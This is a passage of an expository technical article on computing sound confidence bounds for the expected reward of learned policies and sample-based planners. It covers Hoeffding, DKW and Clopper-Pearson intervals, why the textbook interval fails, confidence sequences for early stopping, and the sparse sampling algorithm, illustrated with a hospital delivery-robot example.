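# Confidence bounds on expected reward from sample-based planning, and their use in certifying learned policies

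## What a bound on expected reward says

A confidence bound on expected reward states that a given way of acting earns at least (or at most) some amount on average, with a limit on how often the method used to compute the bound is wrong. The bound is computed from trial runs, which are usually simulated. Such bounds apply to sequential decisions under uncertainty, where a robot, a network controller or a treatment plan acts many times in a row, chance affects each outcome, and a numerical reward measures how well things went. Reinforcement learning trains such systems by trial and error, while planning computes good actions from a model of the environment. In both, someone has to decide whether the result is good enough to use.

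That decision is hardest when nobody can inspect the system being tested. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) describes telecom operators who buy software from several vendors to control antenna tilt and transmission power. To protect its intellectual property, a vendor may deliver the software as a sealed program or a remote service, so the operator can only feed in observations and read off actions. Running the software many times and analyzing the results statistically is then close to the only test available. Seeing the software's internals would often not help much, since a learned controller is typically a neural network, whose behavior is very hard to predict from its weights.

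### The delivery robot

A small example introduces the vocabulary. A robot has 50 steps to carry a parcel across a hospital. It receives a reward of 1 − t/100 for delivering the parcel at step t and no reward at any other step, so its total reward is zero if it doesn't deliver the parcel within 50 steps. The robot can use the corridor, which always takes 8 steps, or the lift, which takes 4 steps if it is waiting and 16 if it is not. The lift is waiting half the time. Once the robot has set off, it cannot turn back.

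The *return* is the total reward collected in one run. It is 0.92 by the corridor and either 0.96 or 0.84 by the lift, and it always lies between 0 and 1. In tasks with no fixed end, the return usually discounts later rewards so that the sum stays finite. A *policy* is a rule that chooses an action, possibly at random, from what the agent has observed. "Always take the lift" is a policy, and so is a neural network that turns camera images into motor commands. The *value* of a policy is its expected return from a given start, which may be a single situation or a random draw from several. The lift policy has a value of ½ × 0.96 + ½ × 0.84 = 0.90, although no single run returns 0.90. A *rollout* is one run of a policy from start to finish, simulated or real.

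The robot's world is a *Markov decision process* (MDP), a model with states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. Here the state consists of the robot's position, the number of steps used so far and, at the lift door, whether the lift is there.

An MDP can be given as an *explicit model* or a *generative model*. An explicit model lists the transition probabilities, such as the ½ for a waiting lift, so we can calculate a policy's value from them. The standard recursion, given in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026), starts at the last step and works backwards, setting the value of each state to the immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state. A generative model is a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns a randomly drawn next state and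 a reward, but not the probabilities. *Planning and Learning* (Albrecht and Herrmann, 2024) calls the first a distribution model and the second a sample model.

In *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2001) place the generative model between full tables of probabilities and a single unbroken stretch of experience. It carries less information than the tables, but it lets the user try any action in any state and then go back and try another, which the real world rarely allows. In *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, Kakade (2003) points out that sampling can be useful even when a system is completely known, through equations or some other compact description, because an exact expectation can take much more computation than random samples.

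A *sample-based planner* is an algorithm that chooses actions by simulating possible futures. From the current state, it runs a simulator many times, compares the outcomes and returns one action. The agent takes that action, and the planner starts again from the new state. Sparse sampling and Monte Carlo tree search are the best-known designs.

### Four numbers that are easy to confuse

Once a planner is involved, "how well the robot does" can refer to at least four different numbers.

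The policy of always taking the lift has a value of 0.90. The *optimal value*, the highest any policy can reach, is 0.92, because the corridor is better on average. In a problem of realistic size nobody knows the optimal value, and much of the theory is about bounding it from above and below.

The planner also earns a value when it acts. It takes in a state and returns an action, so it is itself a policy, as Kearns and colleagues stress. The lecture notes *Online Planning* call this the "planner-induced policy" and define soundness by its value alone. A planner is sound, to a given tolerance, if the policy's value is within that tolerance of the optimal value from every state of every MDP.

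The fourth number is the planner's output, an estimate of future reward at the root of a tree. The root is the current state, and the branches are simulated futures. The estimate can be a poor forecast of the reward the robot will actually receive.

A planner with a very small simulation budget might simulate each route twice, average the two returns, pick the route with the higher average and report that average. The corridor's average is always 0.92, but the lift's varies by chance.

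| Two simulated lift rides | Chance | Lift's average | Route chosen | Number reported | Value earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both fast | ¼ | 0.96 | Lift | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| One fast, one slow | ½ | 0.90 | Corridor | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Both slow | ¼ | 0.84 | Corridor | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Averaged over the randomness in its simulations, this planner earns 0.915 but reports 0.93. The lift policy earns 0.90 and the optimal policy earns 0.92, so the average report exceeds what any policy could achieve. The report is highest when the planner is about to choose the worse route. The planner overestimates because it picks the route with the higher simulated average, and a route is more likely to be picked when chance has raised its average. A larger simulation budget shrinks the error.

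The estimate at the root can also be too low, because Monte Carlo tree search spends some simulations on actions that look inferior in order to learn more about them. Suppose 70 of 100 simulations go by the corridor and 30 by the lift. The average over all 100 is then about 0.914, although the robot will take the corridor and earn 0.92. *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Boltzmann Exploration* (2024) separates the policy that generates the simulations from the policy that recommends the final action, and argues that when the search runs in a simulator, only the recommended action has real consequences. According to *Simple Regret Optimization in Online Planning for Markov Decision Processes* (2012), UCT, a widely used form of tree search, never came with a proper rule for choosing the recommended action. Some programs take the action with the highest estimate, and others take the one the search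 tried most often. Until a rule is chosen, the planner has no definite expected reward to bound.

Neither a fixed policy nor a planner can beat the optimal value, so a lower bound on any policy's value is also a lower bound on the optimum, and an upper bound on the optimum is also an upper bound on every policy's value. But a lower bound on the optimum is not a lower bound on every policy's value. Even if some policy earns at least 0.91, the one the hospital is about to install may earn less. The number at the root may be higher or lower than any of these values.

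Which bound is useful depends on the decision. In *Policy Certificates* (Dann, Li and colleagues, 2018), a learning algorithm outputs, before each episode, an interval for the expected return of its current policy and an upper bound on how far that policy falls short of the best one. A doctor needs the interval to check that treatment reaches some minimum outcome. An investor might use the upper bound to estimate how much an imperfect trading strategy could be costing.

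### What the confidence level means

Now suppose the tester does not know how often the lift is waiting and has only a simulator. The tester runs the lift policy 1,000 times and finds an average return of 0.90. Using a concentration inequality, a theorem that limits how far an average is likely to be from its expected value, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that the policy's expected return is at least 0.86.

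The 95% is a property of the method. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) defines it in terms of repeating the entire test many times with fresh runs. Some share of the resulting intervals would contain the true value, and the method is *sound* if that share never drops below the stated level, whatever the true value is. The paper surveys tools for statistical model checking, which estimates properties of probabilistic models from random simulations, and finds that many use textbook formulas whose intervals miss the true value more often than the stated level allows.

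The 95% confidence applies to the claim that the average return is at least 0.86. It does not mean that 95% of deliveries will return 0.86 or more, and in fact half of the lift rides return 0.84. Dann and colleagues state that their certificates cover the expected return and not the reward of the next episode, which is too random to predict. Whether the average is the right thing to guarantee depends on the use. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a warehouse robot, which can slip occasionally as long as it maintains its throughput, with a medical decision, where even one bad outcome is unacceptable.

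The 95% is also not the probability that this particular policy's value is at least 0.86. That value is a fixed number, and giving it a probability would require a prior assumption about how good such policies tend to be. For example, if 1,000 candidate policies each have a true value of 0.85, a sound method at the 95% level may, on average, give up to 50 of them a lower bound of 0.86 or more, and all of those bounds would be false.

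A lower bound on expected reward reflects how many rollouts were sampled, which the average alone does not. If ten rollouts and a thousand rollouts both average 0.90, the same inequality gives a lower bound of 0.51 for the ten and 0.86 for the thousand.

The bound also limits the more serious error for an approver, which is accepting a policy that falls short. Suppose the hospital requires a value of at least 0.85 and approves a policy only if its lower bound reaches that figure. A policy whose true value is below 0.85 can then pass only if its bound is above that true value, which a sound 95% method allows in at most 5% of tests. If the hospital used the sample average instead, a policy with a true value just under 0.85 would pass nearly half the time.

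The drawback is that some good policies do not pass at the first attempt. The decision procedure of Budde and colleagues therefore has three answers. In the hospital's case, it returns "yes" if the lower bound reaches the requirement, "no" if the upper bound stays below it, and "unknown" otherwise. The ten-rollout test returns "unknown", and the remedy is more rollouts. GS and colleagues distinguish the confidence level, which governs statistical uncertainty, from the acceptance threshold, which expresses how much risk the buyer will tolerate. Raising one does not make up for a careless choice of the other.

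### The form of a certificate

A *certificate* is a bound on a policy's value together with its confidence level, its model and its assumptions. Its core is one line:

Pr[ V(π) ≥ L ] ≥ 1 − δ

Here π is the policy, V(π) its value, L the lower bound computed from the rollouts, and 1 − δ the confidence level. Schnitzer and colleagues specify that the probability is over the randomness of the rollouts, so another test would change L but not V(π). The full certificate for the robot is that in this simulator, from the loading bay, over 50 steps and with this reward, the lift policy has a value of at least 0.86, with 95% confidence, based on 1,000 rollouts.

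The inference from the rollouts to a claim about the hospital rests on five premises.

1. The tester fixed the policy before the test and did not use the test rollouts to build or choose it.
2. The rollouts are independent of one another and come from the conditions of use.
3. Every return lies between two limits known in advance.
4. The simulator is right.
5. The reward measures what matters.

Each of these conditions matters. Dann and colleagues warn that the usual methods for evaluating a policy guarantee little or nothing when the policy was learned from the same batch of data. GS and colleagues keep episodes independent by resetting the simulator to a new random state and drawing new noise for each one. Kakade notes that results for a finite number of samples require bounded rewards, and the robot's rewards are defined to lie between 0 and 1.

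The simulator and the reward are harder to deal with, because the rollouts can't show whether either is right. GS and colleagues model the vendor's training environment and the client's evaluation environment as two separate MDPs, each with its own transition probabilities and reward, since a vendor may have trained for a target that leaves out something the client cares about. Schnitzer and colleagues leave to future work the case where the distribution of tasks in deployment differs from that in the test.

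The bound follows only if all five premises hold, and the 5% allowance covers only the chance of drawing unrepresentative rollouts. Suppose the lift is waiting one time in ten in the real hospital, but half the time in the simulator. The lift policy is then worth 0.852, so the certified lower bound of 0.86 is false. More simulation would increase the error, since a million rollouts would raise the bound to almost 0.90.

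## Bounding the value of a fixed policy from rollouts

Sound methods for computing a bound like the robot's 0.86 require only independent rollouts, a number of rollouts fixed in advance, and known limits on the return. Most are variants of an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963.

### Hoeffding's inequality

Let G₁, …, Gₙ be the returns of n independent rollouts, with each return between a and b. Let Ḡ be their average and V the value of the policy. For a given margin ε, the lower bound Ḡ − ε is wrong when it exceeds V, so we need to limit the probability that Ḡ ≥ V + ε.

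1. Pick any positive number λ. The average is at least V + ε exactly when exp(λ Σ(Gᵢ − V)) is at least exp(λnε). Markov's inequality states that a non-negative random quantity reaches a level c with probability at most its expectation divided by c. So the chance is at most exp(−λnε) times the expectation of exp(λ Σ(Gᵢ − V)).
2. Because the rollouts are independent, that expectation is a product of n separate expectations, one for each rollout.
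3. Each factor is at most exp(λ²(b − a)²/8), whatever the distribution of returns. This is Hoeffding's lemma, and it is where the limits a and b come in.
4. The chance is therefore at most exp(−λnε + nλ²(b − a)²/8). Choosing λ = 4ε/(b − a)² makes this as small as possible.

The result is

Pr[ Ḡ ≥ V + ε ] ≤ exp( −2nε² / (b − a)² )

MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* has a slightly more general form, for sums, in which every variable may have its own limits. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives the margin to subtract from the average:

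ε = (b − a) √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

For the robot, with returns between 0 and 1, 1,000 rollouts and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.039. The lower bound is 0.861, which the robot's certificate rounds to 0.86. For a two-sided interval, the tester splits the 5% between the two directions, which replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(2/δ). The margin grows to 0.043, and the interval is [0.857, 0.943].

The margin shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many rollouts. Because δ appears inside a logarithm, going from 95% to 99.9% confidence takes only about twice as many. The size of the model does not appear in the formula. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about bounds for robots that learn from human demonstrations, where neither the confidence nor the tightness depends on how many dimensions the robot's observations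 have.

The width of the confidence interval is proportional to the range b − a. If the tester knew that the lift ride always takes between 4 and 16 steps, every return would lie between 0.84 and 0.96, and the same 1,000 rollouts would give the interval [0.895, 0.905]. But the tester has to know these limits before the test. Taking them from the smallest and largest returns in the sample voids the guarantee, because the sample may not include the one ride in ten thousand on which the lift breaks down and the return is 0.

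### Success or failure

Sometimes the hospital only cares whether the parcel arrives in time. The return is then 1 or 0, and the value of the policy is its probability of success. Masashi Okamoto proved a bound for this case in 1959, and it coincides with Hoeffding's for b − a = 1. The bound is valid but loose when the success rate is near 1, because its margin is the same for every success rate, even though outcomes vary much less near 1 than near ½.

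The Clopper-Pearson interval, from 1934, uses the exact binomial distribution instead. If k of n rollouts succeed, the lower end of the interval is the success probability at which the chance of k or more successes is δ/2. The upper end is the success probability at which the chance of k or fewer successes is δ/2. If all 100 deliveries arrive in time, the lower end solves p¹⁰⁰ = 0.025, which gives 0.964. Okamoto's bound gives 0.864 from the same data.

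Clopper-Pearson needs the most rollouts when half of them succeed, but even then it needs fewer than Okamoto's bound. Budde and colleagues calculate that estimating a probability to within 0.01 at 95% confidence takes 18,445 rollouts with Okamoto's bound and at most 9,701 with Clopper-Pearson. They recommend Clopper-Pearson and advise against using Okamoto's bound for probabilities at all.

The interval is still slightly wider than necessary, because successes come in whole numbers and its coverage usually cannot be exactly 95%. Vincent and colleagues want as few rollouts as possible, since each one takes time on a real robot, so they remove the excess by adding a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes. The resulting lower bound has exactly the stated confidence and is the tightest possible, but two testers with identical data will get slightly different bounds.

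### A band around the whole distribution

For returns that can take many values, the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality (DKW) usually does better than Hoeffding's. It concerns the cumulative distribution function F(x), the probability that a return is at most x. Let F̂(x) be the share of observed returns that are at most x. Then

Pr[ the largest gap between F̂ and F exceeds ε ] ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

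With 1,000 rollouts at 95% confidence, ε is again 0.043, but it is now a margin in probability rather than reward. At that confidence level, the true cumulative distribution is within 4.3 percentage points of the observed one at all reward values simultaneously.

The distributions inside this band with the lowest and highest means bound the policy's value. Moving the highest 4.3% of the observed returns down to the lowest possible return, a, gives the first distribution, and its mean is the lower bound. Moving the lowest 4.3% up to b gives the second, and its mean is the upper bound.

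If all 1,000 rollouts return 0.9, the DKW lower bound is 0.957 × 0.9 + 0.043 × 0 = 0.861, and the upper bound is 0.957 × 0.9 + 0.043 × 1 = 0.904. Hoeffding's interval for the same rollouts is [0.857, 0.943], twice as wide. How much narrower the DKW interval is depends on where the returns lie within their limits, as the table shows for four samples of 1,000 returns with an average of 0.9.

| Observed returns | Limits | Hoeffding | DKW |
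|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.9 | 0 to 1 | [0.857, 0.943] | [0.861, 0.904] |
| Half 0.96, half 0.84 | 0 to 1 | [0.857, 0.943] | [0.859, 0.907] |
| 900 ones, 100 zeros | 0 to 1 | [0.857, 0.943] | [0.857, 0.943] |
| All 0.9 | 0 to 10 | [0.471, 1.329] | [0.861, 1.291] |

Budde and colleagues prove that the DKW interval always lies inside Hoeffding's and is at best half as wide. On 44 test problems, with 500,000 runs each, Hoeffding's interval was on average 1.72 times as wide as the DKW interval. Most of this gain is at the upper end, so the first two rows are less useful than the last for someone approving a policy. The last row shows that the DKW lower bound does not depend on b, so the bound is no weaker when a tester can give only a very generous upper limit on the return.

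*Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) points out that the same band also bounds quantiles and the average of the worst outcomes, with no need to divide the 5% among them.

### Why the textbook interval is unsound

Another common interval is Ḡ ± 1.96 s/√n, where s is the sample standard deviation. For the lift policy, s is 0.06 and the interval is about [0.896, 0.904], more than ten times narrower than Hoeffding's. It also doesn't require bounds on the return. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of independent returns approaches a normal distribution as n grows. But the theorem only describes the limit, so it doesn't establish how many rollouts are enough when the distribution is unknown.

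Budde and colleagues illustrate the failure with a tiny Markov chain, which is an MDP with no choice of action. It gives a reward of 1,000 with probability 1/1,000 and otherwise nothing, so its expected reward is 1. They ran it 500 times, computed the 95% interval, and repeated the procedure to measure the interval's *coverage*, the share of intervals that contain the true value. It was about 39%.

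The chance of seeing the payoff at least once in 500 runs is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 39%. In the other 61% of tests, every run returns 0, the standard deviation is 0, and the textbook interval shrinks to the single point 0, which excludes the true value of 1. Hoeffding's inequality, with limits of 0 and 1,000, gives an upper bound of about 61 for the same all-zero sample. This bound is valid but loose, and narrowing the margin to 0.5 would take about 7.4 million runs. Clopper-Pearson gives a tighter bound. After 500 zeros, it bounds the probability of any payoff at 0.0074, and since no payoff exceeds 1,000, the expected reward is at most about 7.4. The textbook interval would miss a rare disaster in the same way.

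We can compute the coverage of an interval for a success probability p exactly, by adding up the binomial probabilities of all the success counts whose interval contains p. Several popular intervals, including the Wald, Wilson score and Agresti-Coull intervals, reach the stated level only on average over all values of p. Budde and colleagues reasonably reject this as insufficient, since a tester has one policy with one unknown p and can't average over the others. A preprint of their paper listed the Wilson interval with a continuity correction as sound, but the published version classed it as unsound, because its coverage dips slightly below the stated level when the confidence is high and p is close to 0 or 1.

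Budde and colleagues tested whether the intervals are more reliable on realistic models than on a chain designed to cause problems. They used 44 instances from a standard benchmark collection, with quantities such as the number of rounds a network needs to elect a leader or the time until several stations have sent all their messages. They computed each interval 5,000 times at the 95% level, using 1,000 runs where the number of runs was fixed. Chow-Robbins, in the table below, is a stopping rule that recomputes the textbook interval after every run and stops once it is narrow enough.

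| Method | Instances with significantly low coverage | Lowest coverage | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (textbook) | 10 of 44 | 90.8% | 94.6% |
| Student's t | 9 of 44 | 90.2% | 94.7% |
| Chow-Robbins | 16 of 44 | 72.3% | 93.7% |
| Hoeffding | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| DKW | 0 | 99.9% | 100.0% |

With a fixed 1,000 runs, the textbook interval was wrong about 9% of the time in its worst case on these models, instead of the intended 5%. A tester who wants a rough idea of a policy's value may well accept that. Relying on the interval for a certificate is riskier, because nobody knows in advance whether the policy at hand resembles the benchmark models or the chain with the rare payoff. The sound methods were right practically every time when 95% would have been enough, so their intervals were wider than these models required. When Budde and colleagues fixed the precision and used Hoeffding's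 inequality to determine the number of runs, the method hit a ten-minute time limit 39 times.

Budde and colleagues surveyed existing statistical model checkers. Of the eight that estimate probabilities from a fixed number of runs, five used a sound method by default, though three of these relied on the wasteful Okamoto bound. Of the ten that accept a target precision, only two used a sound method by default. For expected rewards, only Cosmos and Plasma Lab used a sound method, Hoeffding's inequality, and only where an upper limit on the reward was obvious. PRISM, one of the best-known tools, used Student's t throughout. Nimal had added confidence intervals for expected rewards to PRISM, along with a Hoeffding-based alternative, in a 2010 Oxford master's dissertation, *Statistical Approaches for Probabilistic Model Checking*. Budde and colleagues have since changed the defaults of their own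 tool, modes, to Clopper-Pearson for probabilities and DKW for rewards from a fixed number of runs.

### Where the limits on the return come from

Every sound method for bounding expected reward needs at least one limit on the return, and how easily the tester can find that limit depends on how rewards accumulate.

Discounted returns are easy to bound. If each reward lies between 0 and r_max, and every step multiplies later rewards by a factor γ below 1, the return can't exceed r_max/(1 − γ). With r_max = 1, this limit is 20 for γ = 0.95 and 100 for γ = 0.99. The number of rollouts required by Hoeffding's inequality grows with the square of the range, so γ = 0.99 requires 25 times as many rollouts as γ = 0.95 for the same margin. Simulated rollouts also have to end, and stopping after H steps lowers the return by at most γᴴ r_max/(1 − γ). With r_max = 1 and γ = 0.95, this loss falls below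 0.01 at H = 149. Because rewards are never negative, a lower bound on the shortened return is also a lower bound on the full one.

When the number of steps has a fixed limit, the return is at most that number times the largest reward for one step. This bound is always valid but often very loose. For the delivery robot it is nearly 50, although the robot delivers only once and can't earn more than 1. If 50 were used as the upper bound on the return, Hoeffding's margin for 1,000 rollouts would exceed 2, which is too large to be useful, while the DKW lower bound for the lift policy would remain at 0.859. Budde and colleagues found the same pattern in their experiments, with DKW lower bounds close to the true value and upper bounds hardly better than Hoeffding's.

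The limit on the reward must hold for every run. Nimal applied the Hoeffding-based method to a program that simulates a six-sided die with coin tosses, using the number of tosses as the reward. The program needs 3.67 tosses on average, and Nimal entered 4 as the maximum. But a quarter of runs take five or more tosses, so the theorem does not apply, even if the estimates look good.

If a run earns a reward for each coin toss until some result appears, its total reward has no upper limit, although long runs are rare. When rewards are unbounded like this, no amount of sampling gives a sound and useful upper bound on the expected reward. An event with probability τ and reward v/τ adds v to the expected value, however small τ is. If τ is far below 1/n, then n runs will almost certainly miss the event and look the same whether v is 1 or a billion.

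In theory, knowledge of the model can restore the upper bound. Budde and colleagues consider a Markov chain that always reaches its goal eventually, and suppose that the tester knows bounds on the number of states, the smallest transition probability p_min and the largest reward. From any of the S states, some path leads to the goal within S steps, and its probability is at least p_min to the power S. The chain therefore has at least this probability of finishing in every stretch of S steps, so the probability of a long run falls exponentially with its length, and the contribution of long runs to the expected reward can be bounded. But even for a chain with five states, p_min = 0.05, rewards of at most 1 and a permitted error of 1, the formula requires more than 100 million stretches of five steps.

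A lower bound is still possible, because the DKW lower bound doesn't use the upper limit. The tester sets the highest fraction ε of the returns to zero and then takes the average. The result is a sound lower bound for any non-negative return with a finite expected value. It converges to that value as the number of runs grows, but the tester can't know how close it is. In the experiments of Budde and colleagues, ten times as many runs shrank the gap by a factor of 2.6 on average. Their follow-up includes a model with 17 billion states, in which a collector draws four coupons at a time until all 15 kinds have turned up. The true expected number of draws is 12.82. They obtain a lower bound of 10.08 from 100 runs and 11.82 from 1,000 runs. The upper bound is infinite in both cases.

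A lower bound is enough to certify that a policy earns a required reward, even when the reward is unlimited. But many unlimited quantities are costs, such as time, energy or money, and these need an upper bound, which sampling alone can't supply. For example, knowing that a collection will take "at least 11.82 draws" on average doesn't assure the collector that it will be finished soon. In practice, the solution is to build a limit into the task, as the hospital's 50-step rule does.

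### Stopping when the interval looks narrow

Every method so far assumes that the tester fixes the number of rollouts in advance. Testers usually prefer to run a few hundred rollouts, check the interval, and continue until it is narrow enough or the lower bound meets the requirement.

With Hoeffding's inequality, the tester can calculate the n needed for a target width before starting, because the width depends only on n. The widths of the Clopper-Pearson and textbook intervals also depend on the data. A Clopper-Pearson interval is narrower when nearly all rollouts succeed, so a test that stops once it reaches the target width tends to stop early if it happens to begin with a run of successes, before many failures have occurred. Budde and colleagues computed the coverage of this procedure for a target margin of 0.05 and a level of 90%, and it falls below 90% for some success probabilities,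 although each interval on its own is sound. The Chow-Robbins rule has the same flaw and also uses an unsound interval, which is why its coverage dropped as low as 72.3%.

More generally, each look at the data is another chance to be wrong. If the tester computes a 95% interval after 100 rollouts and another after 200, the chance that at least one of them misses the true value may be as high as 10%. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, consider any interval for a probability that contains the sample average and shrinks at the usual rate of 1/√n. They prove that for small enough δ there are success probabilities for which the chance that every interval contains the true value is zero. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the sample average strays from the true value infinitely often by amounts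 of order √(ln ln n / n), which eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of 1/√n.

"Eventually" can be a very long time, since ln ln n is only about 3 for a billion rollouts. Kueffner and colleagues report that they found no case in which existing programs built on Hoeffding's inequality fail reliably, because that bound has so much slack. They object instead to the correctness proofs. In statistical model checking for MDPs, an algorithm samples, computes bounds and repeats until the bounds are close. Most earlier work used the full allowed error probability in every round, which invalidates the proofs. They name six such papers and only one that divides the error probability properly among the rounds, and the original code for that one had a bug in the division. The slack is also a weak defense, because switching to a tighter interval to reduce the number of rollouts removes it.

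The simplest valid procedure is to compute the number of rollouts needed in the worst case and run exactly that many, as with the 9,701 above. A tester can also allocate part of the 5% error probability to a rough first estimate, use that estimate to choose the size of the main test, and allocate the rest to the main test.

To look repeatedly, the tester can fix a schedule and divide the 5% allowance among the looks. The shares must total at most 5%, even over infinitely many looks. For example, look i can get a share proportional to 1/i². If the tester looks after every 100 rollouts, Hoeffding's margin at the tenth look is then 0.066, compared with 0.043 for a single test of 1,000 rollouts. Halving the share at each look works badly when the looks are evenly spaced, because the logarithm in the margin then grows linearly with the number of rollouts. With a look every 100 rollouts, the margin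 never falls below 0.059, however long the test runs. Kueffner and colleagues show that halving works only if the gaps between looks also grow.

A *confidence sequence* removes the schedule altogether. It is a series of intervals, one after each rollout, with the property that

Pr[ every interval in the series contains V ] ≥ 1 − δ

The guarantee here covers all n together, rather than one value at a time as with an ordinary interval, so the tester may stop at any time and for any reason.

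One way to build such a sequence is through betting. To test whether the policy's success probability is 0.8, a gambler who believes it is 0.9 starts with 1 euro and bets against 0.8. Each success multiplies the gambler's money by 0.9/0.8, and each failure multiplies it by 0.1/0.2. If 0.8 is correct, the gambler's expected wealth stays at 1 euro, and by Ville's inequality the chance of ever reaching 20 euros is at most 1/20. The tester can therefore reject 0.8 with 95% confidence if the gambler reaches 20 euros, which takes 26 successes in a row from the start. The tester plays one such game against every possible success probability, and the values not rejected form the interval. In practice the gambler updates the forecast from the rollouts so far, which is allowed as long as the forecast for each rollout comes before its result. Similar games work for the average of any bounded quantity,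 so the method covers bounded returns as well as successes.

Being free to stop at any time makes the bound looser. A tester who had committed to 14 rollouts in advance could have rejected 0.8 and every lower value after 14 straight successes. The loss of precision can stay small in long tests, because the best confidence sequences shrink at the rate √((ln ln n + ln(1/δ)) / n), and the extra ln ln n term hardly grows. Kueffner and colleagues compared methods on random distributions with up to 100,000 samples and report losing "surprisingly little precision" relative to a Clopper-Pearson interval computed once.

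Vincent and colleagues recommend writing a test plan before the first rollout, specifying the number of rollouts and the rule for drawing starting conditions. They recommend using a confidence sequence if the results will decide when the test ends. They also warn against conditions that drift during the test, such as daylight fading between a robot's first run and its last. No stopping rule can correct for this drift, because the rollouts no longer come from the same distribution.

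## Sparse sampling: planning with a proven error bound

Rollouts measure what a fixed policy earns, but not how much more another policy could earn. Finding that out requires comparing actions whenever the agent has a choice, in a world that may have too many states to list. Sparse sampling, an algorithm Kearns and colleagues published in 1999, does this using only a simulator and has a proven error bound. Most later tree-search planners build on it.

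### The algorithm

The algorithm estimates action values. The *action value* Q*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards:

Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[ V*(s′) ]

Here R(s, a) is the immediate reward, γ the discount factor, s′ the random next state and V* the optimal value. The best action in s is the one with the highest action value. The right-hand side contains two unknowns, the expectation and V* itself. Sparse sampling replaces the expectation with an average over C simulated next states, and V* with a recursive call to the same procedure. C is the width of the resulting tree and H its depth. From a state s:

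1. If no depth remains, return an estimate of 0 for every action.
2. For each action, call the simulator C times from s and keep the C next states.
3. Run the whole procedure from each of these next states, with one step less of depth. The highest action value it returns is the estimate of that state's value.
4. For each action, average the C state values, multiply by γ and add the immediate reward. The result is the estimate of Q*(s, a).
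5. At the root, where the depth is H, return the action with the highest estimate.

Sparse sampling builds a new tree for every decision. With k actions, each node has kC children, so the full tree has about (kC)ᴴ nodes. The planner that simulated each of the robot's routes twice was a small version of this method, with a width of 2 and a single decision.

### The theorem

Suppose every reward lies between −Rmax and Rmax, so that no value exceeds Vmax = Rmax/(1 − γ) in size. The user picks a tolerance ε, and the remaining settings follow from it:

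λ = ε(1 − γ)² / 4

H = log_γ(λ / Vmax), rounded up

C = (Vmax² / λ²) × ( 2H ln(kH Vmax² / λ²) + ln(Rmax / λ) )

Kearns and colleagues prove that the planner's value is then within ε of the optimal value at every state, and that choosing one action takes time of order (kC)ᴴ.

The theorem has no confidence level, although the planner relies on random samples. Kakade explains that this is because the planner's value is an expectation, which already includes the occasions when an unlucky tree leads to a bad action. The value lost on those occasions is part of ε.

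### Why it works

For example, if there are two actions, γ = 0.5, rewards are between −1 and 1, and ε = 0.5, then Vmax = 2, λ = 1/32 and H = 6.

Truncating the tree introduces an error of up to 2 at the leaves, because the algorithm assigns them a value of 0. Six rounds of discounting reduce this error to at most 2 × 0.5⁶ = 1/32 at the root, which equals λ.

*Sampling at one node.* If V* were known exactly at the C sampled states, the average of those values would differ from the true expectation only by chance, and Hoeffding's inequality would limit the probability of an error above λ to 2 exp(−λ²C/Vmax²). Shen, in *Theoretical Analysis of A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning*, points out that the original paper omits the leading 2. When rewards can be negative and γ is above about 0.71, the exponent should also be smaller in magnitude, by a factor of up to 2. Both corrections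 change C by at most a modest factor.

*Up the tree.* In reality the algorithm has only estimates of V* at the sampled states. If these are wrong by at most α, their average is off by at most α as well, and sampling adds at most λ. Discounting then multiplies the total by γ. Taking the maximum over actions does not enlarge the error, because if every estimate is within some distance of the truth, so is the highest one. The error therefore follows the rule

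new error = γ(λ + old error)

starting from Vmax at the leaves. After H levels it is at most λ/(1 − γ), or 1/16 in the example.

This holds only if no node in the tree has an unlucky sample. Increasing C adds nodes that could fail, but the number of nodes grows only as a power of C, while each node's failure probability falls exponentially. The formula makes C large enough to keep the total failure probability below λ/Rmax, which is again 1/32.

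If every estimate at the root is within 1/16 of the truth, the chosen action is at most 1/8 worse than the best one, because its estimate may be 1/16 too high and the best action's 1/16 too low. In the remaining 1/32 of cases, the chosen action may lose up to 4, which adds at most 1/8 to the expected loss. Each decision therefore loses at most 1/4 in expectation. Over all steps, the policy's discounted losses add up to at most (1/4)/(1 − γ) = 1/2, the chosen ε.

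The last step relies on new samples for every decision. *Online Planning* advises against reusing sampled next states in later calls. With reused samples, an unlucky draw at a state would mislead the agent each time it returned there.

### Why the number of states does not matter

Neither H nor C depends on the number of states. Hoeffding's inequality does not depend on the size of the model, but the proof needs all the averages to be accurate at once. Requiring this at every state of the MDP would make C grow with the logarithm of the number of states, so *Online Planning* counts only the states that the tree reaches. These states are themselves random, but their failure probabilities can still be added up because the algorithm draws the samples at a state only after reaching it, so how it got there does not bias them.

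The planner needs only the expected value of the next state for each action, and a sample average is enough to estimate it. It doesn't need accurate transition probabilities, so it can use a tree that is a very poor model of the world. Kakade notes that in a continuous state space, the real next state is generally not in the tree the planner has just used.

The alternative is to sample every action in every state and compute a policy for the whole MDP. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the minimum number of simulator calls for this approach as proportional to |S|k / ((1 − γ)³ε²), where |S| is the number of states. This number grows linearly with the number of states and polynomially with the horizon, while the number for sparse sampling doesn't depend on the number of states but grows exponentially with the horizon. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the example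 needs 64 calls per state.

### What it costs

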